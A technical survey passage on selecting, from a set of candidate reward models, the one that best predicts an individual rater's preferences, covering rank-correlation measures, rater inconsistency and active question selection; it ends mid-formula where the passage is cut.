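# Selecting reward or preference models that match an individual rater's judgments

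## What it means for a reward model to match one rater

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers of language models rely on these numbers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and asking a human every time would be far too slow. Because people judge differently, a model can fit the average of a large group and still fit one member badly. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how to find the model that best predicts the judgments of one person, the rater, who may be a paid annotator or someone who uses a chatbot.

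Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks this training method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

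### From comparisons to scores

The preferences usually come as pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public set of human ratings of chatbot answers. When asked whether it knew who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. People find this sort of choice much easier than writing an ideal answer. But a comparison only gives the order of the two answers, so converting comparisons into scores requires an assumption.

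Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preference, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction at all, as Lambert points out, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. (A preference model, in the narrow sense, skips the score and returns only which of two answers a person would prefer.)

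To train a reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the two scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when they chose the other. Training lowers the total penalty over all comparisons.

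### Why the result is nobody in particular

Nothing in this procedure depends on who made each choice. A pooled model is trained on many people's judgments and used unchanged for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "postulating a single user" whose preferences are the population's average. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. The best-fitting reward gap between the answers is then 0.04, practically a tie. A system that always gives the majority answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time.

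The loss can be large even when each person is predictable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who wants formal answers and another who wants casual ones, whose choices cancel in training so that both styles end up with the same score. If half the population picks the formal answer nine times in ten and the other half picks the casual one nine times in ten, no rule that ignores who is asking can be right more than half the time, while one that accounts for who is asking can be right 90% of the time.

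A pooled probability of 73% is therefore ambiguous. It could describe one person who picks A 73 times out of 100, or 100 people of whom 73 always pick A and 27 never do. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, build on the second reading, in which the Bradley-Terry model describes a population of people who each choose consistently. Comparisons can distinguish the two cases, at least in principle, only if they identify the rater. The mathematical change needed is small. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each type of person a separate reward function.

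Reward models trained on different criteria can rank answers very differently. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one reward model on comparisons about which answer was more helpful and another on comparisons about which was more harmless. Each ordered about 73% of its own kind of comparison correctly and about 32% of the other kind, well below chance. A general-purpose reward model ordered 68% of the helpfulness comparisons and 52% of the harmlessness comparisons correctly. Most pairs of raters would probably differ less than this, because the two criteria are opposed. Where raters agree, it is better to pool their data. Barreto and colleagues show that if all users share the same preferences, a model able to tell them apart gains nothing and will generally need more data to reach the same error.

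### The selection problem

One way to serve a particular rater is to pick from models that already exist. Call the candidate set r₁, …, r_K. There is one rater, a supply of prompts with two answers each, and a budget of n questions. After n answers, a selection method has to name one candidate. What counts is that candidate's pairwise accuracy on comparisons the rater has yet to make, meaning the share in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater goes on to choose. The shortfall against the best candidate in the set is the regret:

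Regret = accuracy of the best candidate − accuracy of the chosen candidate

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) poses the same problem for classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories. At each step, the method chooses an item for an expert to label, then selects the classifier that currently seems best. Matching a rater is harder because the rater gives an opinion that might change the following week, whereas the expert in this paper gives the true label.

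A selection method can also have zero regret and still choose a poor match. If every candidate scores long answers higher and the rater prefers short ones, even a perfect method can only choose the closest of several poor matches. The make-up of the candidate set therefore matters as much as the method. Candidates can be publicly available reward models or models fitted to other people. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user and keeps these models as a bank. Lee and colleagues use a single network with 100 output heads, which add 0.03% to the parameter count and each fit the training data differently. They found that the average of the heads often did worse than one well-chosen head.

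Selecting a model differs from training one and from testing one. Training changes a model's parameters, so it can fit a rater whom no existing candidate suits, but it needs more answers because it has far more possibilities to rule out. In a small artificial test by Lee and colleagues, reweighting the existing heads beat fine-tuning when labels were few, and fine-tuning did better once they were plentiful. Testing estimates how good one model is. A person could test all K candidates separately and keep the best, but Kay and colleagues found this much more wasteful than asking only about what separates the candidates.

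Selecting a reward model for one rater means using that rater's judgments to choose among reward models. Best-of-N selection instead uses a fixed reward model to choose among answers. For each prompt, a system generates N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does this with eight answers per prompt.

### Why no model reaches 100%

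Raters sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be changes to "about the same", which the scale also allowed, rather than reversals.

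It is tempting to read 68% as the highest accuracy any model could reach for these raters. That is too pessimistic, because in a retest both answers can be slips, whereas a model's prediction meets only one. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out the correction. They define a person's primary label as the one the person would give most often if asked again and again with no memory of earlier answers. Let p be the chance that any single answer departs from it. Two answers to the same either-or question then disagree with probability

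2p(1 − p)

Self-agreement of 68% means disagreement of 32%, which gives p = 0.2. A model that always predicted the rater's usual choice would match a new answer 80% of the time.

The 80% ceiling is generous because it is calculated with the same p for every pair. If a rater is instead certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, self-agreement is still 68%, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%. The true ceiling lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how unevenly the rater's doubts are spread across pairs.

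The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of choices on a test restricted to "much better" judgments. If the 73.9% self-agreement on such pairs is the ceiling, the model has about one percentage point left to gain. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, the ceiling could be as high as 85%, which would leave about twelve. The test used only 291 of the 821 usable judgments, and these were the ones on which people are most consistent, so accuracy on everything a rater might be asked would presumably be lower.

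Inconsistency also shrinks the measured differences between candidate models, which makes the better one harder to identify. If a rater's answers flip at random 20% of the time, two models whose accuracy on the rater's usual choices differs by 10 points will differ by only 6 points on the recorded answers.

Raters also contradict themselves within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people talk with four language models at once, then rate each conversation from 0 to 100 and rank the four. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases. Over the whole ordering, the average rank correlation (a measure of how closely two orderings agree, where 1 is perfect) was 0.57. Kirk and colleagues use these figures as the ceiling when they test how well a language model can stand in for a person, which is fairer than expecting perfect agreement.

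A more radical worry is that a rater may have no stable preferences to match. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They doubt that there was any preference to measure. In 136 of 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical material twice, the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. Many of the contradictions they examined came from bland content like the greeting, and they accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Still, anyone who wants to fit a model to one person should first check that the person's preferences are stable.

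It applies to evidence of disagreement between people, too. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of human preference labels at 60 to 75%, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) people agreed with one another on only 56.0% of comparisons of how persuasive two arguments were. Such numbers look like proof that tastes differ. But if people agree with themselves only about 68% of the time, a good part of that disagreement could be noise that no personal model will ever predict. (The tasks differ, so nobody can just subtract one figure from the other.)

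### Why accuracy needs fresh judgments

A candidate chosen because it fits a rater's answers will appear more accurate on those answers than it really is. Suppose twenty candidates guess at random, independently of one another, and the rater answers ten questions. The chance that at least one candidate matches the rater on eight or more is about two in three. Its reported accuracy on those ten questions would then be at least 80%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

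To avoid overestimating how well a model matches a rater, an evaluator can set aside some of the rater's judgments, choose the model without them, and measure accuracy only on them. Results from Gordon and colleagues suggest how large the overestimate can be in a related task, predicting how individual annotators would label toxic comments. Their predictor was wrong on 16.3% of the labels it had trained on and 22.2% of the labels it had not seen.

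Which judgments to hold out for testing depends on the claim. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* held out whole people, so its 72.8% measures how well one model predicts the judgments of people it wasn't trained on. Showing that a model matches a particular rater requires held-out judgments from that rater, which should also concern the kinds of prompts the rater will use. Kay and colleagues review cases in which accuracy on one dataset was unrelated, or even negatively related, to accuracy on another, so a model chosen for matching someone's judgments on cooking questions may poorly predict what they want from legal advice.

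### Four ways to serve one rater

The most direct approach is to collect some of the rater's judgments and keep whichever existing reward model predicts them best. This requires few judgments if there are few candidate models, but it can never do better than the best candidate.

Barreto and colleagues build a model for each new rater instead of choosing a ready-made one. The model is a weighted sum of components learned from many people, and they fit only the weights to the new rater. This can work for someone whom no ready-made model suits, provided the components capture what that person cares about.

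Another approach is to ask the rater to describe in words what makes a good answer. A language model then judges answers using that description, so it needs no comparisons from the rater.

The remaining view is that one strong model trained on pooled ratings does nearly as well as a personalized one for almost everyone, because people mostly want the same things. In Kirk and colleagues' blind trial, 530 people picked their first choice from four language models. They picked the model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time and the one tuned to the individual 31.8% of the time.

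Much of this dispute is about facts. If a rater's departures from the average do not last, a personal model has no advantage over the pooled one. If they do last, the number of comparisons needed to detect them matters, since few people will answer hundreds of questions for a slightly better chatbot. Asking raters what they value avoids those comparisons, but only works if their answers match their choices. Of the people who returned for Kirk and colleagues' study, 92% still endorsed the description of a good AI system that they had written two years before, which suggests that such statements are stable but not that they predict choices. The dispute is also about what the match is for, since a model could predict a rater's choices very well, including a weakness for flattery, and so pick answers that serve the rater worse.

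## Choosing from a fixed set of models by comparing rankings

The simplest way to find a reward model for one rater is to have the rater rank a few answers from best to worst, have every candidate model score the same answers, and keep the candidate whose order is closest to the rater's. This requires no training. The rater doesn't have to explain a taste they may be unable to put into words, and nobody has to know the "true" reward behind it. Because the method uses only scores, the candidates can be commercial models whose inner workings are secret. Ranking also uses the rater's time efficiently, since ordering five answers gives ten pairwise comparisons and ordering twelve gives 66. Anyone who doubts the result can look up the pairs on which the chosen model and the rater disagree.

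### Kendall's tau and its treatment of ties

The usual measure of closeness is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. To compute it, take every pair of answers and count how many the rater and the model put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. If neither ever ties two answers,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / number of pairs

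Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so a model that orders 90% of the pairs correctly has a tau of 0.8.

Ties complicate this. A rater may find two answers equally good, and a model that grades answers from 1 to 5 will give many of them the same grade. Kendall's version of 1945, tau-b, allows for both:

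tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the model and the rater put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the model ties, and Y₀ those that only the rater ties. Pairs tied by both the model and the rater drop out of the formula, so a model gets no credit for matching the rater's ties.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which tau-b barely separates two programs that grade translations, although one agrees with human scores far more often. People gave four of the six translations the same score. One program reproduces this four-way tie and makes a single mistake elsewhere, so it is right about 14 of the 15 pairs. The other breaks the tie arbitrarily and is right about only 9. Their tau-b values are 0.78 and 0.77. The paper recommends using the percentage of pairs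 each program gets right, with matching ties counted as correct, which gives 93% and 60%.

Ties aren't a problem for many reward models, because they give scores to several decimal places and almost never score two answers the same. If no candidate ties any answers, tau-b puts the candidates in the same order as pairwise accuracy on the pairs where the rater had a preference. When some candidates tie answers and others don't, tau-b can favor a model that gets fewer pairs right. Suppose a rater ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a model gives the first three one grade and the last two a lower one. It has six pairs right, none wrong and four tied, so its tau-b is 0.77, although its grades don't show which of the top three the rater likes best. A model that has no ties and gets eight of the ten pairs right has a tau-b of only 0.6.

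Tau-b is undefined when a model gives every answer to a prompt the same grade, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If evaluators average tau-b over many prompts and leave out the undefined cases, tied scores can inflate the average. Deutsch and colleagues raised one program's average by a large margin by rounding its scores into a few buckets, which removed the hard cases from the average.

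### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) applied tau-b to reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Instead of written answers, a person ranks trajectories, which are records of what the agent did. A reward function gives a number for each step, and a trajectory's return is the sum of these numbers, with later ones counting for less. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the tau-b between the person's ranking of the trajectories and their ranking by return.

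Their example is a self-driving car. The reward function gives a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function agrees with human judgment on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Some earlier ways of grading a reward function needed a correct one for comparison, but this method uses a person's ranking instead. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) graded five methods of learning a reward function on simulated robots, using the simulator's own reward as the reference, and got coefficients from −0.01 to 0.88.

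The rater doesn't have to rank everything, because the coefficient counts only the pairs they compared. A rater who prefers A to C and B to C, but hasn't compared A with B, contributes two pairs. Separate comparisons on different prompts work just as well. But if the rater skips pairs that are hard to decide, only the easy ones remain, and every candidate model looks better than it is.

Because only the order counts, a model that scores answers from 0 to 1 can be compared directly with one that scores them from −20 to 20. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for tasks that never end, where adding β to the reward at every step adds β/(1 − γ) to every return. Here γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. In a task that ends, an extra point per step favors longer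 trajectories and can reverse their order.

The coefficient also stays the same under potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, if the trajectories start in the same state or their starting states are drawn from the same distribution. Developers assign each state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state), so the trajectories' returns change by the same amount and keep their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the starts differ, some choice of Φ will reverse the order.

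For text, the prompt corresponds to the starting state. Because Bradley-Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt, the scores can have a different zero point for each prompt. A rater should therefore rank answers to the same prompt, and a close match within prompts doesn't guarantee that a score of 4 on one prompt means a better answer than a 3 on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* by using reward models to pick the best answers from a pool that covered many prompts. In one set of experiments, the model with the highest within-prompt accuracy picked a lower-rated set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating.

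### Overall agreement or the rater's favorite

A model can match the rater's ranking better overall and still be worse at picking the rater's favorite answer. Suppose again that the rater ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E. Model 1 ranks them B, A, C, D, E. It swaps only the top two, so 9 of 10 pairs agree and tau is 0.8. Model 2 ranks them A, E, D, C, B. It is right about the four pairs that include A and wrong about the other six, so tau is −0.2. If a system shows the rater only the top answer of these five, Model 2 is the better choice because it ranks A first.

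That advantage depends on A being there. If the system has only some of the five answers to choose from, each model returns the rater's favorite among them this often:

| Answers on offer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 of 10 sets | 4 of 10 sets |
| 3 | 7 of 10 sets | 6 of 10 sets |
| 4 | 2 of 5 sets | 4 of 5 sets |
| 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

When Model 1 misses, it returns B, the rater's second choice, but when Model 2 misses, it returns the worst answer on offer.

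Agreement on the top choice is the right criterion when the rater will see only the model's top-ranked answer from each set, as in best-of-N selection. Overall agreement is the better guide when the model must judge answers of every quality. This is the case when its scores are used to filter out bad answers or to train a language model, since most answers early in training are mediocre. Muslimani and colleagues make a similar argument for agents that learn while in use, where behavior during learning matters as well as the final result.

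The top-choice criterion also needs more rankings to be reliable. A model that orders five answers at random puts the rater's favorite first one time in five, but it reaches a tau of 0.8 or more in only 5 of the 120 possible orders, about 4% of the time. On a single ranking, Model 2's success could easily be luck, while Model 1's is much less likely to be. Neither criterion accounts for how strongly the rater prefers one answer to another, because a ranking doesn't include that information. If the rater only slightly prefers A to B, Model 1's one mistake hardly matters to the rater.

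A compromise is to give more weight to mistakes near the top, as *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) does with a weighted form of tau. This makes the result harder to interpret. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) notes that, with such weights, zero no longer means that two rankings are unrelated. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two orderings of the same six reward models and got 0.92 on one top-weighted measure, 0.57 on another, 0.34 on a weighted tau and 0.26 on an unweighted rank correlation. Anyone choosing between candidates should apply the same measure to all of them and not read much into the absolute size of the scores.

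### Eleven practitioners choosing for someone else

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested whether their coefficient helps people pick a good reward function. They recruited 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning and gave them a small game, Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and tries to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. People find it surprisingly hard to write a good reward function for this game.

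The participants first learned the rules, then studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, that supposedly came from an expert. They then repeatedly chose between two reward functions, trying to pick the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. Every participant worked under three conditions. They saw only the reward functions in the first, each function's coefficient as well in the second, and in the third also a plot showing where the function's ranking differed from the expert's. To find out which choice was better, the researchers trained agents on both functions with three learning algorithms and many settings.

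| Condition | Picked the better function | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The paper's headline figure is a 41% relative increase in success, which corresponds to a rise of 28 to 30 percentage points. Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than guessing, which would have been right half the time, and three participants made no mistakes. The reductions in workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not, and they exclude the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

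The participants also voted on the three conditions, two of which included the coefficient. All 11 said that one of those two made choosing easiest, and nine (82%) found the information in one of them most useful. The 82% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random voting would give those two conditions nine or more votes nearly a quarter of the time. Most participants liked the condition with the plot best, and two liked the coefficient alone least because it summarized too much.

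Instead of asking an expert, the researchers produced the ranking by counting the steps the agent spent not hungry, and they used the same count to decide which reward function was better. The coefficient therefore measured agreement with the standard that later decided success, without the noise of a real person's judgments. The choices were also easier because most of the paired functions performed very differently. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function spent an average of fewer than two of 200 steps not hungry, compared with roughly 30 to 52 for the better one. Candidate reward models for a chatbot user would usually be much closer together.

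The participants were also choosing on behalf of somebody else. People choosing for themselves know things about their own taste that no ranking of 12 items contains, and might notice that the winning model is wrong about something they care about. On the other hand, selecting a model for a rater doesn't require a practitioner, since a program can take the candidate with the highest coefficient. The benefits in workload and ease of use then disappear, and the remaining question is whether a high coefficient goes with a good result.

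A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and eleven practitioners then set the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. All eleven could see which clip in each pair their function scored higher, but only six also saw the coefficient, a summary number. Agents trained on those six people's functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The gap is large, but with so few people the standard errors are 18 and 20 points, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

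### Filtering rewards for a racing game

Comparing rankings is especially useful when testing a candidate takes a lot of time and hardware. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) describes a system that turns a written request, such as winning races with good sportsmanship, into an agent that drives in the video game Gran Turismo 7. Fully training each agent takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation consoles.

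In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions, and the system keeps the five that agree best with the preferences it has stored so far. It then trains an agent on each, for less time than a finished agent would need. A model that can process video compares every pair of agents, which gives ten new preferences, and a person writes comments on the winner to guide the next round. The system measures agreement with the simple form of tau, twice the share of matching preferences minus one, which is enough because the judging model is not allowed to declare ties.

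The judge is therefore a simulated rater, but a fairly good one. It agreed with human experts on 74% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 79%. The full system produced agents that met the limits on collisions and on leaving the track in all ten runs, and in three runs they beat GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with an expert-designed reward function. A version with one reward function per round met the limits in eight runs and beat GT Sophy in one.

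The filter probably didn't help much, as the researchers themselves concluded. The simpler version lacked both the filter and the choice among five trained agents, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. When the researchers checked the filter by itself, the score predicted which agent the judge would prefer clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences. In the actual runs, the filter had no preferences to use in the first round and 30 in the fourth.

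A chatbot user would not necessarily need to make 100 comparisons. In the racing system, the score has to predict whether a reward function that agrees with the judge about old drives will produce a new driver the judge likes. Choosing a reward model to predict a rater's judgments does not require this indirect prediction. The test does show that an agreement score can be worthless at first and useful later, and that the change can't be detected from the score itself.

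### When the closest match misleads

The method always produces a winner, even if every candidate is bad. In Ma, Gao and colleagues' test, each pair contains one answer that meets a particular user's wishes and one that ignores them. The best of 17 general-purpose judges, which knew nothing about the user, ordered between 72% and 76% of the pairs correctly, depending on the subject. These scores may overstate how well the judges match individual users, because people also rated the preferred answers somewhat higher for general helpfulness. The test has only one question per user, so it can't show how much better each user would do with a model of their own. But someone who picked from these 17 without checking the scores could easily mistake a mediocre match for a good one.

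A partial remedy is to look at the winner's tau as well as its rank, and to include a good pooled model among the candidates. If no candidate clearly beats the pooled model, the rater can keep it. The alternative is to train a new model, which takes more data. Muslimani, Du and colleagues turned their coefficient into a training objective and used it to fit a reward function to the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons. Agents trained on that function landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's built-in reward.

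A guessing model is also more likely to match the rater closely on a ranking than on the same number of separate comparisons. If it places A above B and B above C, it must also place A above C, so getting some pairs right makes it more likely to get others right. A guessing model gets at least nine of ten pairs right 4% of the time when the pairs come from a ranking of five answers, but only 1% of the time when they are unrelated.

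Results from the Hungry-Thirsty environment suggest that a small set of ranked trajectories can order reward functions much as a large set does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on random sets of 12 trajectories and again on a set of 1,200. On average, the two orders of the reward functions had a correlation of 0.83, so about one pair of functions in twelve was ordered differently. With 25 trajectories, the correlation was 0.93. These figures are encouraging, but the trajectory rankings contained no human error, and many of the functions differed greatly in quality. The number of comparisons a real rater needs has to be calculated separately.

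The choice of answers matters as well as their number. If all the candidates put two answers in the same order, the rater's opinion of that pair raises or lowers every score equally. In the five-answer example, Models 1 and 2 both put A above C, D and E, so those three of the ten comparisons don't help choose between them. Such agreement is more common when the candidates are similar. In the Gran Turismo system, the generated reward functions mostly combined the same components with different weights, and after the researchers adjusted the weights, the functions correlated almost perfectly with the best one.

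Publicly available reward models seem to be more varied. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten of them scored every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. So some answers do separate such candidates, but an ordinary sample may contain few of those answers.

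Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues advise ranking trajectories that show very different behavior, and took theirs equally from poor, middling and good agents. This is sensible for finding a broken reward function but can be unhelpful for matching personal taste, because any competent candidate will put a good answer above a terrible one, and so will nearly any rater. Taste shows more in choices between answers of similar quality, which are also harder to judge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models track average human ratings less well on such answers. Raters are also less consistent when they see little difference. The most useful answers for a rater to rank are those that the candidates order differently. A program can find these before the rater starts, because it needs only the candidates' scores.

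## Choosing each next question to separate the remaining models

Suppose only two reward models remain in the candidate set. The first correctly predicts 90% of a rater's choices and the second 85%, but nobody knows this yet. They disagree on 15% of comparisons, and the first is right on two thirds of those. If a program picks comparisons at random, about 85 of every 100 questions will not help choose between the models.

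This is the case for active selection, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose each next question. It can drop models that have clearly lost and ask questions on which the remaining ones disagree. But a model's accuracy on these questions doesn't measure its general accuracy. The second model above is right on only a third of the disputed comparisons, although it predicts 85% of ordinary choices. An evaluator still needs a random sample of the rater's judgments to find out how good the winner is.

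### The basic loop

The program begins with a probability for each candidate, namely the chance that it is the one the rater's choices follow. These can all be equal, or higher for models that matched earlier raters. The program then repeats four steps:

1. For each available pair of answers, it estimates how much the rater's choice would reduce its uncertainty about the candidates.
2. It shows the rater the most informative pair.
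3. It raises the probability of the candidates that agree with the rater's choice and lowers the others, using Bayes' rule.
4. It stops if one candidate is far enough ahead or if no remaining question is worth asking.

Suppose eight candidate models are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.125, and the rater's choices follow one of them but depart from it 20% of the time. Four candidates score answer A higher, four score B higher, and the rater picks A. This choice had an 80% chance under each model that scored A higher, so each of those models' probabilities becomes 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. For the other four, it becomes 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025. Dividing by the total, 0.5, makes the probabilities add up to one again, giving 0.20 for each candidate that agreed with the rater and 0.05 for each of the others.

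Kay and colleagues describe an earlier method, ModelSelector, that uses an equivalent rule. It multiplies the probability of each model that predicted the label correctly by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is a setting that controls how much each label shifts the probabilities. With ε = 0.2 the factor is 4, which gives the same 0.20 and 0.05 after rescaling.

To compare possible questions, the program needs a measure of information. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about it is

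H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a question is then

H(overall chance that the rater picks A) − average over candidates of H(chance of A if that candidate is right)

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this form because it is much easier to compute. The program needs only each candidate's predictions and doesn't have to calculate a new set of probabilities for every answer the rater might give. The result is high when the candidates make confident predictions that contradict one another.

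For the even split, the overall chance is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. Each candidate leaves a 20% chance of a departure, so the second term is H(0.2), or 0.72 bits. The difference is about 0.28 bits. Less even splits give less:

| Candidates favoring each answer | Chance the rater sides with the larger group | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 5 and 3 | 57.5% | 0.26 bits |
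| 6 and 2 | 65% | 0.21 bits |
| 7 and 1 | 72.5% | 0.13 bits |
| 8 and 0 | 80% | 0 |

If a question splits the candidates seven to one and the rater sides with the lone candidate, that candidate's probability rises from 0.125 to 0.36. But this happens only 27.5% of the time, and the more likely answer changes the probabilities very little.

With a perfectly consistent rater, three questions that each split the remaining candidates evenly would identify one of eight. If 20% of answers differ from the true model's, the candidate that agrees with all three answers has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. A program that wrongly assumed a 5% rate would calculate 0.95³, or 86%, and might stop asking questions too soon. The assumed error rate matters as much as the choice of questions. It should cover lasting differences of taste as well as slips, because no candidate is likely to match the rater exactly.

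The loop is greedy, meaning it picks each question as if it were the last. Houlsby and colleagues note that planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, and that the greedy approach can perform nearly as well.

### Questions a person can answer

Assuming a flat error rate is convenient but unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on close calls. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely, the question that halves the range is whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Nobody can tell these speeds apart, so the answer is practically random.

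Volume removal, a popular rule, chooses the question expected to eliminate the most remaining models. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule. The rule works in practice only because the search usually returns a different question. Information gain, another rule, gives such a question the lowest possible score, zero, because it subtracts the rater's own uncertainty about the answer.

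Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's choice is more informative when the candidates disagree by a larger reward gap. Suppose half the candidates put answer A ahead of B by 2, and the other half put B ahead by 2. The rater's choice then gives an average of 0.47 bits of information about which half matches the rater. If the gaps are only 0.2, the candidates are just as evenly divided, but the choice gives only 0.007 bits. This calculation works for reward models from different developers only if their scores are first put on a common scale, since a gap of 2 may be large for one model and trivial for another.

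A later study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), compared the two rules with simulated and real users. With information gain, users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, and learning was faster.

Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop asking questions. They give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the expected information. The program should stop when every remaining question has a negative value. This rule is optimal for a program that chooses questions by information gain, but someone has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the rater's time.

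Two reward models that agree on 98% of comparisons differ in accuracy by at most two percentage points. Once all the remaining candidates agree that often on the rater's usual prompts, the program can pick any of them.

### Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, ranked ten reward models by having them compete on the cases where they differed most. They took 1,000 prompts and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Every reward model scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models, A and B, they then calculated a discrepancy for each pair of answers to a prompt:

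|(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|

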